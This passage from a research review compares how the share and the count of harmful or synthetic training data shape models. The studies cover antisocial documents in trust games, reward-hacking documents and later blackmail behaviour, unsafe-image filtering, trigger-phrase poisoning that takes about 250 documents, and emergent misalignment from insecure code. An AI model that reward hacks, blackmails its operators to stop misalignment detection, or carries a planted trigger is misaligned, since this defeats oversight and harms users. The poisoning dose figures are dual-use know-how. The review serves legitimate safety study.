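A share of 1%, or about 130 documents and 140,000 tokens, produced about three-fifths of the full effect on endorsement. Endorsement was higher at larger shares, though the three copies trained on 10% of the first corpus differed more from one another.

Random guessing would score about 42% on average, because one question format has four options and the other two have two each. The models trained only on web text therefore mostly rejected the antisocial description, while those with a 1% share mostly accepted it rather than just becoming unsure. The test is small, however. With 30 questions and three seeds, 64.4% is 58 of 90 answers, so the exact match between the two corpora is probably a coincidence.

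For either corpus, a Hill function with h = 1 that passes through all three values reaches half its effect at a share of about 0.7%. Three points determine such a curve completely, so the fit can't test whether the formula is right.

In this design, the number of antisocial documents rises with their share. An antisocial document appeared about once every three training steps at a share of 1%, and about once every 30 at 0.1%. The team also plotted endorsement at intermediate points in training against estimated exposure, but they warn against inferring a common exposure threshold from the plot. An exposure of 390 can come from 130 documents seen three times or 390 documents seen once, and the second case involves more varied documents and, in this design, a smaller amount of ordinary text alongside them.

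### Why belief and money follow different curves

Between shares of 1% and 100%, endorsement rose by 33 percentage points for the first corpus and 36 for the second, while the money sent fell by $0.87 and $0.53. These falls may be noise, since the standard errors across the three fully trained copies were $1.22 and $0.91 on a later version of the trust questions. At both shares, the second corpus led to transfers more than a dollar higher than the first, so the choice of corpus affected transfers at least as much as the hundredfold increase in share.

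Kumar and colleagues caution that the money sent need not consistently rise or consistently fall with dose, even if the model learns the documents and endorses their account of users. This is partly because the belief questions are about AI users, whom the documents describe, while the other player in this version of the game is a stranger. A model could accept everything in the documents about AI users without applying it to strangers.

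Even a belief about the other player would not translate smoothly into money. Suppose the model sends s dollars and expects to get back R dollars for each dollar sent. It then expects to finish with

10 − s + R·s = 10 + (R − 1)·s

A player who cares only about the expected amount should send all $10 if R is above 1 and nothing if R is below 1. If antisocial documents gradually lowered R, this player would send everything until R fell below 1 and then send nothing, so the action would follow a threshold curve even though the belief changed gradually.

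The models did not follow this rule either. On the later version of the questions, the original model predicted a return of $11.30 on $10 (R = 1.13) but sent a stranger only $1.54. The antisocial copies predicted $9.73 (R = 0.97) but sent $3.47, more than twice as much, though the difference in predictions is only about as large as its standard error. In OLMo, the antisocial copies predicted a slightly higher return than the prosocial ones ($13.20 against $12.60) but sent about a third as much. Higher stakes might not make models' behavior more consistent with their beliefs. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) varied the starting sum in a trust game, with amounts such as $10, $44 and $100, and found that this consistency changed little for most models.

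The amount sent in the trust game also reflects generosity. In the dictator game, the amount still triples but the other player cannot return anything, so sending money is a gift. The original model gave an unfamiliar person nothing. Copies trained on the first antisocial corpus gave $3.02, and those trained on the second gave $9.39, nearly twice what they sent in the trust game. The two corpora produced almost the same stated beliefs about AI users, so something else in the training must have made the models so generous, and it obscures the effect of distrust on the dose curve.

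Training on text with no message about people's motives can also change the amount a model sends. As a further control, the team trained a copy on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault, such as a frost that kills a vineyard's buds. Its beliefs about AI users and the return it expected from the other player stayed close to the original model's, but it sent $2.50, compared with the original's $3.50 on that version of the test. The team trained only one such copy, so the difference needs to be replicated.

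The amount sent can rise and then fall as the dose increases if one effect of the documents raises it, another lowers it, and the two level off at different doses. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with 4chan text. The mixtures in the dose experiment also range from no web text to nearly all web text, which could add to either effect. Five doses with three seeds each can show a large, steady trend in behavior, but they are unlikely to distinguish a small rise and fall from noise of about a dollar.

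### Diluting documents about reward hacking

A second experiment varied the share of synthetic documents and measured misaligned behavior instead of trust. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. For example, a program can exit before the tests run, so that no test fails. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning sometimes become misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this wider misalignment by first teaching the model that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws.

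They generated about 56,000 documents with this message and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, on an equal mixture of these and ordinary web documents. They then tried two mixtures with smaller shares of the generated documents. The last column is calculated from the shares and totals.

| Share of synthetic documents | Total documents | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
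| 50% | 112,908 | about 56,500 |
| 10% | 112,900 | about 11,300 |
| 1% | 149,899 | about 1,500 |

The first two mixtures were the same size, and the most diluted one was a third larger. The number of synthetic documents fell by a factor of about 38, so this experiment does not separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number either.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another language model tries to draw out bad behavior, and two come from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The score was higher than the original Llama's for all three mixtures, and it rose slightly as the share of synthetic documents fell.

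This is weak evidence that a smaller share does more harm, because the blackmail scenario accounts for most of the increase over the original model. In that scenario, the model learns that its operators are about to install a system that can detect misalignment from its internal activity, and it has information it could use to stop them. The rate of misaligned responses was about 0 for the original model and about 90% for the 50% mixture, which adds 0.09 to a ten-part average. On the other nine measures, the average was 0.265 for the original model and 0.298 for the mixture. Jose and Stastny do not know why the rate rose so much in this scenario, and they note that critics have called this kind of test unrealistic.

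The rate was already near its ceiling, so the result looks more like saturation at or below 1,500 documents than an inverse relation. The slight rise may also be chance, since the dilution test seems to have used only one model per mixture. The ordinary text may have contributed too, because training an assistant on raw documents may weaken some of its earlier post-training, and the most diluted mixture contained the most ordinary text. Jose and Stastny compared the mixtures with the original Llama, not with a copy trained on the same amount of web text alone. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues includes web-only models that provide this comparison.

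Jose and Stastny conclude that the extra misalignment may be inherent in teaching this belief, however diluted the training data is. They cite a similar result from an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which documents linking reward hacking to misalignment made models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The exception was one corpus that made up only 1% of the mixture.

The model's behavior matched its beliefs less closely here than in the trust game. Anthropic judges the depth of an implanted belief partly by whether the model uses it in related tasks and keeps it when another model argues against it. The documents changed the model's opinion of reward hacking as intended, and the model trained on the 50% mixture did well on both kinds of test. Jose and Stastny then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded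 cheating. Excluding the blackmail scenario, its misalignment score rose from 0.298 to 0.432, whereas the same training raised the score of the original Llama, which had never seen the documents, from 0.265 to 0.298.

The documents could influence later training when they introduced a new association. In another run, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. After learning to cheat, that model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a link more easily than they can break one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. If so, no single share would be enough for every value, because the amount needed would depend on what the model has already learned.

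### Shares of a fine-tuning run

Both studies fine-tuned an existing assistant rather than pretraining a model, so their shares are not comparable with those of Tice's team. In Kumar and colleagues' 1% mixture, the model processed about 425,000 tokens of antisocial documents, counting repeats. If the original model had trained on 1 trillion tokens, this would be about 0.00004% of its total training. A developer who finds that 1% of a pretraining corpus describes AI users as exploitative therefore can't use the 64.4% figure to predict what the finished model will believe.

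The order of training also differs. In these experiments the documents come last or nearly last, and Tice's team found that a small number of documents was unusually effective in that position. In pretraining, the same documents would be mixed in with billions of others and followed by long post-training.

The documents are also more uniform than web text, since every one presents exploitation as the main reason people use AI. Real reports of misuse usually describe particular cases of fraud or manipulation, and they would appear in training data alongside many accounts of ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues deliberately made the contrast between their corpora as strong as possible. They also trained models on a corpus that mixed the different accounts of users, but their dose series combined antisocial documents only with ordinary web text.

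## Unsafe images: separating share from count

Kumar's team changed the share and the number of their synthetic documents together, as did Jose and Stastny. In training an image generator from scratch, Friedrich and colleagues varied the two separately, which few studies of text have done. They selected images by a safety label, not by a score for values.

### Seven corpora

The generator consists of a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a network with 1.2 billion parameters, which turns random noise into an image that fits those numbers. The team trained the network and left the encoder, Google's T5-Gemma, unchanged. The training data was 7.94 million captioned images made by the image generators Flux and Midjourney. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in nine categories that include nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm.

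The team built seven corpora from this collection and trained one model on each. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or 25.6 million images in total, so each image in a small corpus was repeated far more often than each image in a large one. Each model then generated 10,000 images from 9,000 prompts that each targeted one of the nine unsafe categories and 1,000 ordinary prompts. LlavaGuard checked the images. The fifth column of the table is calculated from the others.

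| Images in corpus | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, copies included | Distinct unsafe images | Times each was seen | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 96,000 | 3 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 96,000 | 13 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 96,000 | 26 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 12,100 | 26 | 21.5% |
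| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,210 | 1,210 | 256 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 96,000 | 26 | 26.2% |

Unsafe output rose with the unsafe share, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Three other classifiers gave the same order for the large corpora with 0, 1.2 and 5% unsafe images, but the rates differed. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the four classifiers' rates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Tripling the network's size made little difference (16.3% with no unsafe images and 19.7% with 1.2%).

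### Equal shares and equal counts

Three of the corpora have a share of 1.2% but very different numbers of unsafe images. If only the number mattered, the model trained on 12,100 unsafe images should have had a rate much closer to the clean model's than the one trained on 96,000. Its rate was instead slightly higher (21.5% against 20.6%), though the difference could be chance. The model trained on the smallest corpus, with 100,000 images in total, had a clearly higher rate of 23.5%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that so small a corpus makes the model worse in general, and its images were less varied by one measure.

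These totals are similar, but the categories differ, according to a breakdown in the first version of Friedrich and colleagues' paper. Nudity and sexual content made up 5.1% of output with no unsafe training images and 7.7% with the large 1.2% corpus, but 6.3% with the corpus of 1 million and 6.5% with that of 100,000. Violence instead rose from 5.5% with the large corpus to 6.8% and 8.6% with the smaller ones. A smaller count therefore seems to have reduced the effect for nudity and sexual content, where a model has to learn what something looks like. The drop is about four times its sampling error, but each figure comes from a single training run.

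Earlier work on image generators also suggests that count matters when the content is very specific. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion models begin to imitate a particular face or art style once their training data contains 200 to 600 pictures of it. The datasets held more than 2 billion images, so the share was tiny. The researchers compared people and styles that were rare or common in the existing data, rather than training models on different numbers of pictures. Their estimate therefore assumes that the rare and common ones are otherwise equally easy to learn.

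The second planned comparison held the count constant at 96,000 unsafe images. Unsafe output was 20.6% with the corpus of 7.94 million images and 26.2% with the corpus of 1 million, where unsafe images made up 9.6%. Count alone can't explain that difference, but repeated exposure could, because training on the smaller corpus used each unsafe image about 26 times instead of three.

To test the effect of exposure, the team trained another model for 200,000 steps on a large corpus with 0.6% unsafe images. Between step 100,000 and step 200,000, the number of unsafe images it had processed doubled, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, measured on 4,000 of the 10,000 prompts. By the end, it had processed about 310,000 unsafe images, the same number as the 1.2% model after 100,000 steps. Two training runs of the 1.2% model had unsafe rates of 20.0% and 19.7%.

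The gap of about one point is small, since each rate has a standard error of 0.6 points and the team trained the 0.6% model only once. It is more convincing that this model's rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every checkpoint from 112,500 steps onward. However, the experiment only doubled exposure, while exposure differs eightfold in the equal-count comparison. The team called filtering "scale-invariant" above about 1 million images in the first version of the paper, but limits the claim to a fixed training budget in the current version.

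### How much halving the share helps

Friedrich and colleagues fitted the Hill function from the first section of this reference to all seven results. With p as the unsafe share in percent, the fitted curve is

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The floor is therefore 16.6%, the curve levels off at about 27%, and half of the possible increase has occurred by a share of 1.2%. The next table shows what the curve predicts for a filter that removes half of the unsafe images from a corpus of 8 million.

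| Share before | Share after | Images removed | Unsafe output before | Unsafe output after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 4.8% | about 384,000 | 26.3% | 25.4% | 0.9 points |
| 1.2% | 0.6% | about 48,000 | 21.9% | 19.9% | 2.0 points |

Each image the filter removes lowers the unsafe-output rate about 18 times as much at the lower starting point. Removing the last 0.6% as well would lower the rate by another 3.3 points. Results from the 0.6% model, which the team trained after fitting the curve, roughly confirm this. Going from 1.2% to 0.6% reduced unsafe output on the 4,000 prompts by 1.6 points, and going from 0.6% to zero reduced it by 2.7.

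That is better evidence for the curve than its close fit. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation between the seven results, compared with 70% for a straight line, but those results cover only four shares. With four adjustable parameters, the curve can pass through the average at each share, and it does. At 1.2%, for example, it gives 21.9%, the average of 20.6, 21.5 and 23.5. The team also mentions that the curve predicted the result for the large 9.6% corpus before they trained that model. But they already had a result for the small corpus with the same share, which made the prediction easy.

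The 100,000-image corpus, which the team treats as an exception, raises the curve at a share of 1.2%. A curve with the same floor that passes through the three other results for large corpora reaches half its effect at a share of about 1.6%, with a steepness of about 1.6. On that curve, halving the share from 9.6% would reduce unsafe output by about 1.0 point, and halving it from 1.2% would reduce it by about 2.2 points, so the practical conclusion still holds. Friedrich and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary web data is already at the half-effect point is less certain, because it depends on the estimate of that point and because the 1.2% share comes from computer-generated images.

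Repeated images are a bigger problem for interpreting the flat part of the curve. The large corpora with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images add only copies of unsafe pictures already in the 1.2% corpus. The team drew the extra copies in equal numbers from the nine categories, so the rare categories consist almost entirely of duplicates. Self-harm made up 0.2% of the original unsafe images, or roughly 200 pictures, and the large 9.6% corpus contains each of them about 400 times. The curve may flatten because the model learns little more from pictures it has already seen many times. A model trained on 829,000 different unsafe images might produce a higher share of unsafe output than 26.4%. The small 9.6% corpus doesn't settle this, because its model saw the same 96,000 pictures just as often.

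Chance is a less likely reason for the flattening. The team trained five models each at shares of 0% and 1.2%, and sampled images from each model with five random seeds. The models' average rates of unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% at a share of 0% and from 21.6% to 22.0% at 1.2%. The first 1.2% therefore does raise unsafe output, by about 4 points on average, although a single model trained without unsafe images can differ from the average by several points. If unsafe output had kept rising beyond a share of 5% as fast as it did between 1.2% and 5%, it would have reached about 31% at a share of 9.6%, well above the measured 26.4%.

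The two published grids of these results probably contain copying errors. In each grid, the first row is identical to the first column, which would be very unlikely if the measurements were separate. A few wrong entries out of 25 would not change the overall pattern, but the exact spread is uncertain.

### Unsafe output from safe training images

Even with no flagged images in its training data, the model produced an unsafe image for one prompt in six, possibly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. At least two of the three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard had passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the rate of unsafe outputs. But the missed images could explain part of it, since the 1.2% of images that LlavaGuard flagged added about 4 points on their own curve.

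The team then trained a model only on images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the corpus and lowered unsafe output from 16.6% to 13.6%. With both corpora at 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered it from 15.3% to 13.8%. Both reductions are within the range of differences between clean models trained with different seeds. Unsafe images that the filter missed may therefore account for a few percentage points of the floor, but not most of it.

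Some peculiarity of Flux and Midjourney pictures might also have caused the unsafe output. The team trained a model on 1.49 million real images from the web that had passed LlavaGuard, and its rate of unsafe output was higher, at 23.1%. They don't establish why, but real photographs may make a model's output more realistic, which could make a classifier more likely to flag it.

The third possible cause of the floor was the text encoder, which had also been trained on web text. The first version of the paper attributed the floor to it. When the team replaced the encoder, T5-Gemma, with SafeCLIP, which was trained to suppress unsafe concepts, the clean model's rate fell to 9.6%. SafeCLIP is a modified version of the CLIP encoder, so CLIP is the fairer comparison. The rate with CLIP was 14.7%, which means the safety training itself lowered the rate by about a third.

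With any of the three encoders, a share of 1.2% added about the same amount:

| Text encoder | Share 0% | Share 1.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.1 points |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% | 3.8 points |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% | 3.4 points |

A safer encoder and cleaner data therefore work largely independently, and a developer who uses both gets most of the benefit of each.

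For the current version, the team looked for unsafe concepts inside T5-Gemma. They computed the average difference between its activations for unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that direction during image generation. Unsafe output rose from 15.6% to 16.8%, compared with 15.4% when they removed a random direction. They now think the floor comes mainly from the image network, which can combine harmless elements into something unsafe. For instance, a model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing. The team tested only one direction, so the encoder may represent unsafe content in some other way. The SafeCLIP result shows that the choice of encoder matters a good deal.

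The floor comes mostly from prompts that produce an unsafe image on some attempts but not others. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a clean model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% produced one on some runs, and only 2% produced one on every run. The single-attempt rate therefore understates how often someone who can retry a prompt will get an unsafe image.

### Ordinary prompts and harmless fine-tuning

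Nearly all the unsafe output came from prompts intended to produce it. The table gives the rates for the four large corpora. The last column shows the overall rate after the team fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged.

| Unsafe share | Ordinary prompts | Prompts for unsafe content | All prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
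| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The share made no visible difference with ordinary prompts, and the team concludes that unsafe training images only matter when someone tries to get unsafe output. But the test used 1,000 ordinary prompts, of which between 5 and 12 led to an unsafe image, so it could easily have missed an increase from 1.0% to 1.5%. An increase of that size would matter for a service that produces millions of images a day. Many of the other prompts come from sites such as Civitai, where people share generated images, so they reflect what some users actually ask for and not only what attackers try.

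Nine-tenths of the test prompts targeted unsafe content, so the overall rates in this experiment are far higher than a typical user would see. The Hill curve mostly describes how models respond to those prompts.

Fine-tuning on harmless pictures raised unsafe output in every model. Among the models trained on the large corpora, the clean one had the largest increase, 8.7 points. Its lead over the 1.2% model shrank from 4 points to 1.3, and its lead over the 9.6% model from 9.8 to 6.9. The order of the four models stayed the same.

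The original fine-tuning made an extreme number of passes through the pictures, about 1,600. When the team later repeated this schedule with the SafeCLIP model on different hardware, the model's images were so distorted that LlavaGuard flagged the distortions. A run with a twentieth of the steps still raised the clean T5-Gemma model's unsafe rate by 8.7 points, so distortion is probably not the main cause. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning raises the unsafe rate whatever the pictures show, because it makes a model more capable and its images more realistic.

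Safety measures that developers add after training can be just as fragile. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators that had unsafe concepts removed after training, includes examples in which fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data brought the concepts back. Similarly, Maini's team found that refusals in text models weakened after math training.

### From images to text

Image generators and language models both learn to imitate their training data, which is some reason to expect share to matter in text too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four text models on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples, with the share of harmful answers ranging from 0 to 100%. They then measured how closely the change in each model's parameters resembled that caused by purely harmful training.

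Share alone explained 92 to 97% of the variation in this measure, and count alone 61 to 76%. At the same share, making the dataset four times larger hardly changed the result. Bao and colleagues measured parameters, not behavior, though their measure tended to be higher in models that were easier to attack. They also trained every model for 100 steps, so exposure rose with share, as in the main image experiment. Their result is evidence against the number of distinct examples as the main cause, but not against exposure.

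The image curve's numbers should not be applied to text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that language models pretrained on larger shares of corrupted text were worse at predicting clean text, with the damage growing roughly as a power of the share. A power law has no plateau, unlike the Hill curve. The exponent also changed with model size and during training, whereas a larger image network gave nearly the same unsafe rates. The text experiments measured general quality rather than safety, so the two curves need not have the same shape. Halder and colleagues also note earlier work suggesting that a nearly constant number of examples may be enough to implant a hidden trigger, whatever their share of the data.

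Whether a single text model's behavior appears to change gradually or at a threshold can also depend on the test, much as the image results depended on the prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model answered directly, its behavior shifted steadily as that share grew. When it reasoned in writing first, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

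Raising the share may not always increase the effect. In some fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a fixed set of examples had more effect after the team diluted it with clean ones. Friedrich and colleagues tested no share above 9.6%, so their results can't show whether the trend reverses at higher shares.

The image results are also difficult to apply to values. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on unsafe images and tested whether the models produced unsafe images. A document that praises obedience, or describes an AI system that deceives its makers, affects behavior less directly, and the model goes through post-training before it becomes the finished assistant. The image experiment is therefore most relevant to toxic text, where training data and output also resemble each other. Even there, timing may matter, as it did for Tice's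 team, but Friedrich and colleagues only tested unsafe images mixed in throughout training.

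## When a few hundred examples are enough

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Several results on language models seem to contradict this, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples changed models that had trained on billions of words.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor before ChatGPT, on 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down positions on eight sensitive subjects, for example that beauty is subjective and that a model should not diagnose illnesses. Ten of the questions targeted subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered broader subjects such as history, science and government policy. A professional writer answered each question in 40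 to 340 words, and the researchers checked the answers against their positions.

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the set at about 120 kilobytes and GPT-3's original training data at 570 gigabytes. The set was therefore about 0.00002% as large. (OpenAI's page gives 0.000000211%, which is the fraction with a percent sign added.)

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained each version on the set twice, which took only 40 parameter updates for most versions. The test had five new questions per subject, and each model answered every question three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model produced it. The table gives the largest model's average ratings on six of the subjects.

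| Subject | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The fine-tuning helped larger models more. It hardly affected general ability, and 17 of 18 test scores stayed within 2 percentage points of the original. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model was not simply repeating what it had read. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from pretraining. If so, the 80 answers taught the model few new values and mostly made it favor attitudes it could already express. The researchers warn that the method may work less well for cultures that are rare in the pretraining data.

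Part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions, whatever values the answers express. A 2021 text predictor often rambled when asked a question, and 80 well-written answers also teach a model to answer. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 neutral snippets of books and encyclopedia articles. The toxicity scores of these copies were between those of the original models and the values-targeted ones. But the snippets were not answers to questions, so this test can't separate the effect of the values from that of the format. Fine-tuning on equally polished answers with the opposite values would separate them, and the paper suggests this for further work.

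The study also doesn't show how the effect on values grows with the number of examples. In early trials with the largest model, the researchers gradually added examples and found that results leveled off at around 60 examples, but they were measuring punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question.

OpenAI has since tried something similar with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The company included in the training a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and its scores on health tests rose even when none of the added conversations were about health or science.

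### The same number for a larger corpus

In fine-tuning, the selected examples make up the whole last stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead scattered poisoned documents at random through pretraining. They wanted to know how many documents it takes to teach a model an abnormal response to a rare trigger phrase, and whether that number grows with the size of the corpus.

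The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 of the special documents, and every combination had three training runs with different random seeds.

Models of all four sizes learned the response from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. They had no visibly weaker effect on the largest model, even though their share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

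Model size and corpus size grew together in this comparison. Larger models may need fewer examples, and that could hide the effect of dilution. To check this, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The results were again similar, so a fourfold change in ordinary text made little difference at a fixed model size. The team did not test a twentyfold change at a fixed model size in pretraining, but it did test an even larger change in fine-tuning.

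The results suggest a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, but the experiment tested only three doses, too few to locate it more precisely. The number of examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI assistant, on sets of 1,000 examples, the model needed 90 triggered examples to give the response more than 80% of the time at a low learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. At one fixed rate, the number was between 50 and 90 for sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the size of the set made little difference.

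The team then varied the share of triggered examples from 0.1 to 5% of the data. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Models that had processed the same number of triggered examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. Putting many of these examples in the same training step made each one less effective, and the team suspects that the number of separate updates matters as well as the number of examples.

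When training continued on ordinary text, Pythia's response rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a pace that depended on how the team had mixed in the examples. Training against the behavior lowered the rate much faster. About 100 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply in English brought its rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. A behavior learned from a small number of examples can therefore be removed with a small number. Baines's team similarly found that 164 conflicting examples erased the effect of their charter documents.

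Some triggered behaviors may last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a more complex one, taught with 0.1% of the pretraining data, remained in a 4-billion-parameter model after three stages of post-training. This result comes from a single run.

### A repeated message without a trigger

Poisoned data can change a model's behavior without a rare trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added short questions and answers to pretraining data that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models of five sizes, with these passages making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence favoring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models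 trained without the passages did so 52 to 55% of the time.

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model trained on more promotional text at the same share. The table orders some of the results by the amount of promotional text, calculated from this ratio.

| Promotional tokens | Share | Model parameters | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | 3.0 points |
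| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | 19.0 points |

Similar amounts have similar effects, even when the shares differ tenfold. The curve rises from the smallest dose with no sign of a threshold, reaches half its height at roughly 300,000 tokens and is almost flat above 3 million. As Souly's team also found, count predicts the effect better than share does. But here too the larger corpora were used to train larger models, which may learn more from the same text. The flattening may also reflect repetition, because there were only 40 different passages for each pair of companies and larger doses consisted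 of more copies of them.

### Raising the share of bad examples in fine-tuning

Other teams have varied the share of bad examples in a fine-tuning set and looked for effects on unrelated topics. Researchers call such effects emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began giving dangerous advice and praising Nazis.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples in each set were correct. The rest contained either obvious or subtle errors, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. A language model graded the answers for quality in the subject and general misalignment.

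The paper is inconsistent about the effect of small amounts of bad data. According to the abstract, training on 10 to 25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the subject but not moral alignment. According to the results section, the effect on both is insignificant, but according to the discussion, dangerous and misaligned answers increase tenfold.

In the graphs for finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the share of correct data went from 10 to 25%, then leveled off. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the examples were incorrect, and in code it did not appear at any share. Most of the recovery was complete by 50% correct data, the minimum a model needs according to the paper, but there was no sharp threshold at that point. The graphs use the original GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data, instead of a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples,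 so any gap between that point and the others may come partly from fine-tuning itself.

A set that is 75% incorrect contains 4,500 incorrect examples, 18 times as many as the 250 documents that were enough for Souly's team. Yet these examples hardly changed the model's general behavior when the other quarter of the set was correct, so a large number of examples is not enough by itself.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations can hide a change in behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

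The results changed when the team added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Most of the effect on GPT-4o was therefore present at 20%, and the team still found misaligned answers in models trained with 5% insecure code.

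These averages rise steadily with the share, but on some single questions the rate peaked at a middle share and then fell, and on others it stayed low and then jumped. One of the questions with a peak offered the model a single wish. To check such cases, the team trained six models at each of three shares (20, 50 and 90%), and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. With eight questions and many shares to choose from, a few reversals could still arise by chance, but noise is unlikely to explain all of them.

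An average can rise smoothly even when the behaviors it covers change abruptly. Suppose the rate on each of eight questions jumps from 0 to 40%, each at a different share of insecure code. Each jump raises the average by only 5 points. A developer who knows only the average can't tell whether a particular behavior is about to appear.

The kind of bad data also matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes mixtures of ordinary chat with bad financial, medical or sports advice. Adding the chat reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not remove it, and the subject of the advice made a much larger difference. Dilution reduced misalignment on ordinary questions much more in the insecure-code models, perhaps because code, unlike bad advice, does not look like ordinary conversation.

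### Rare contexts

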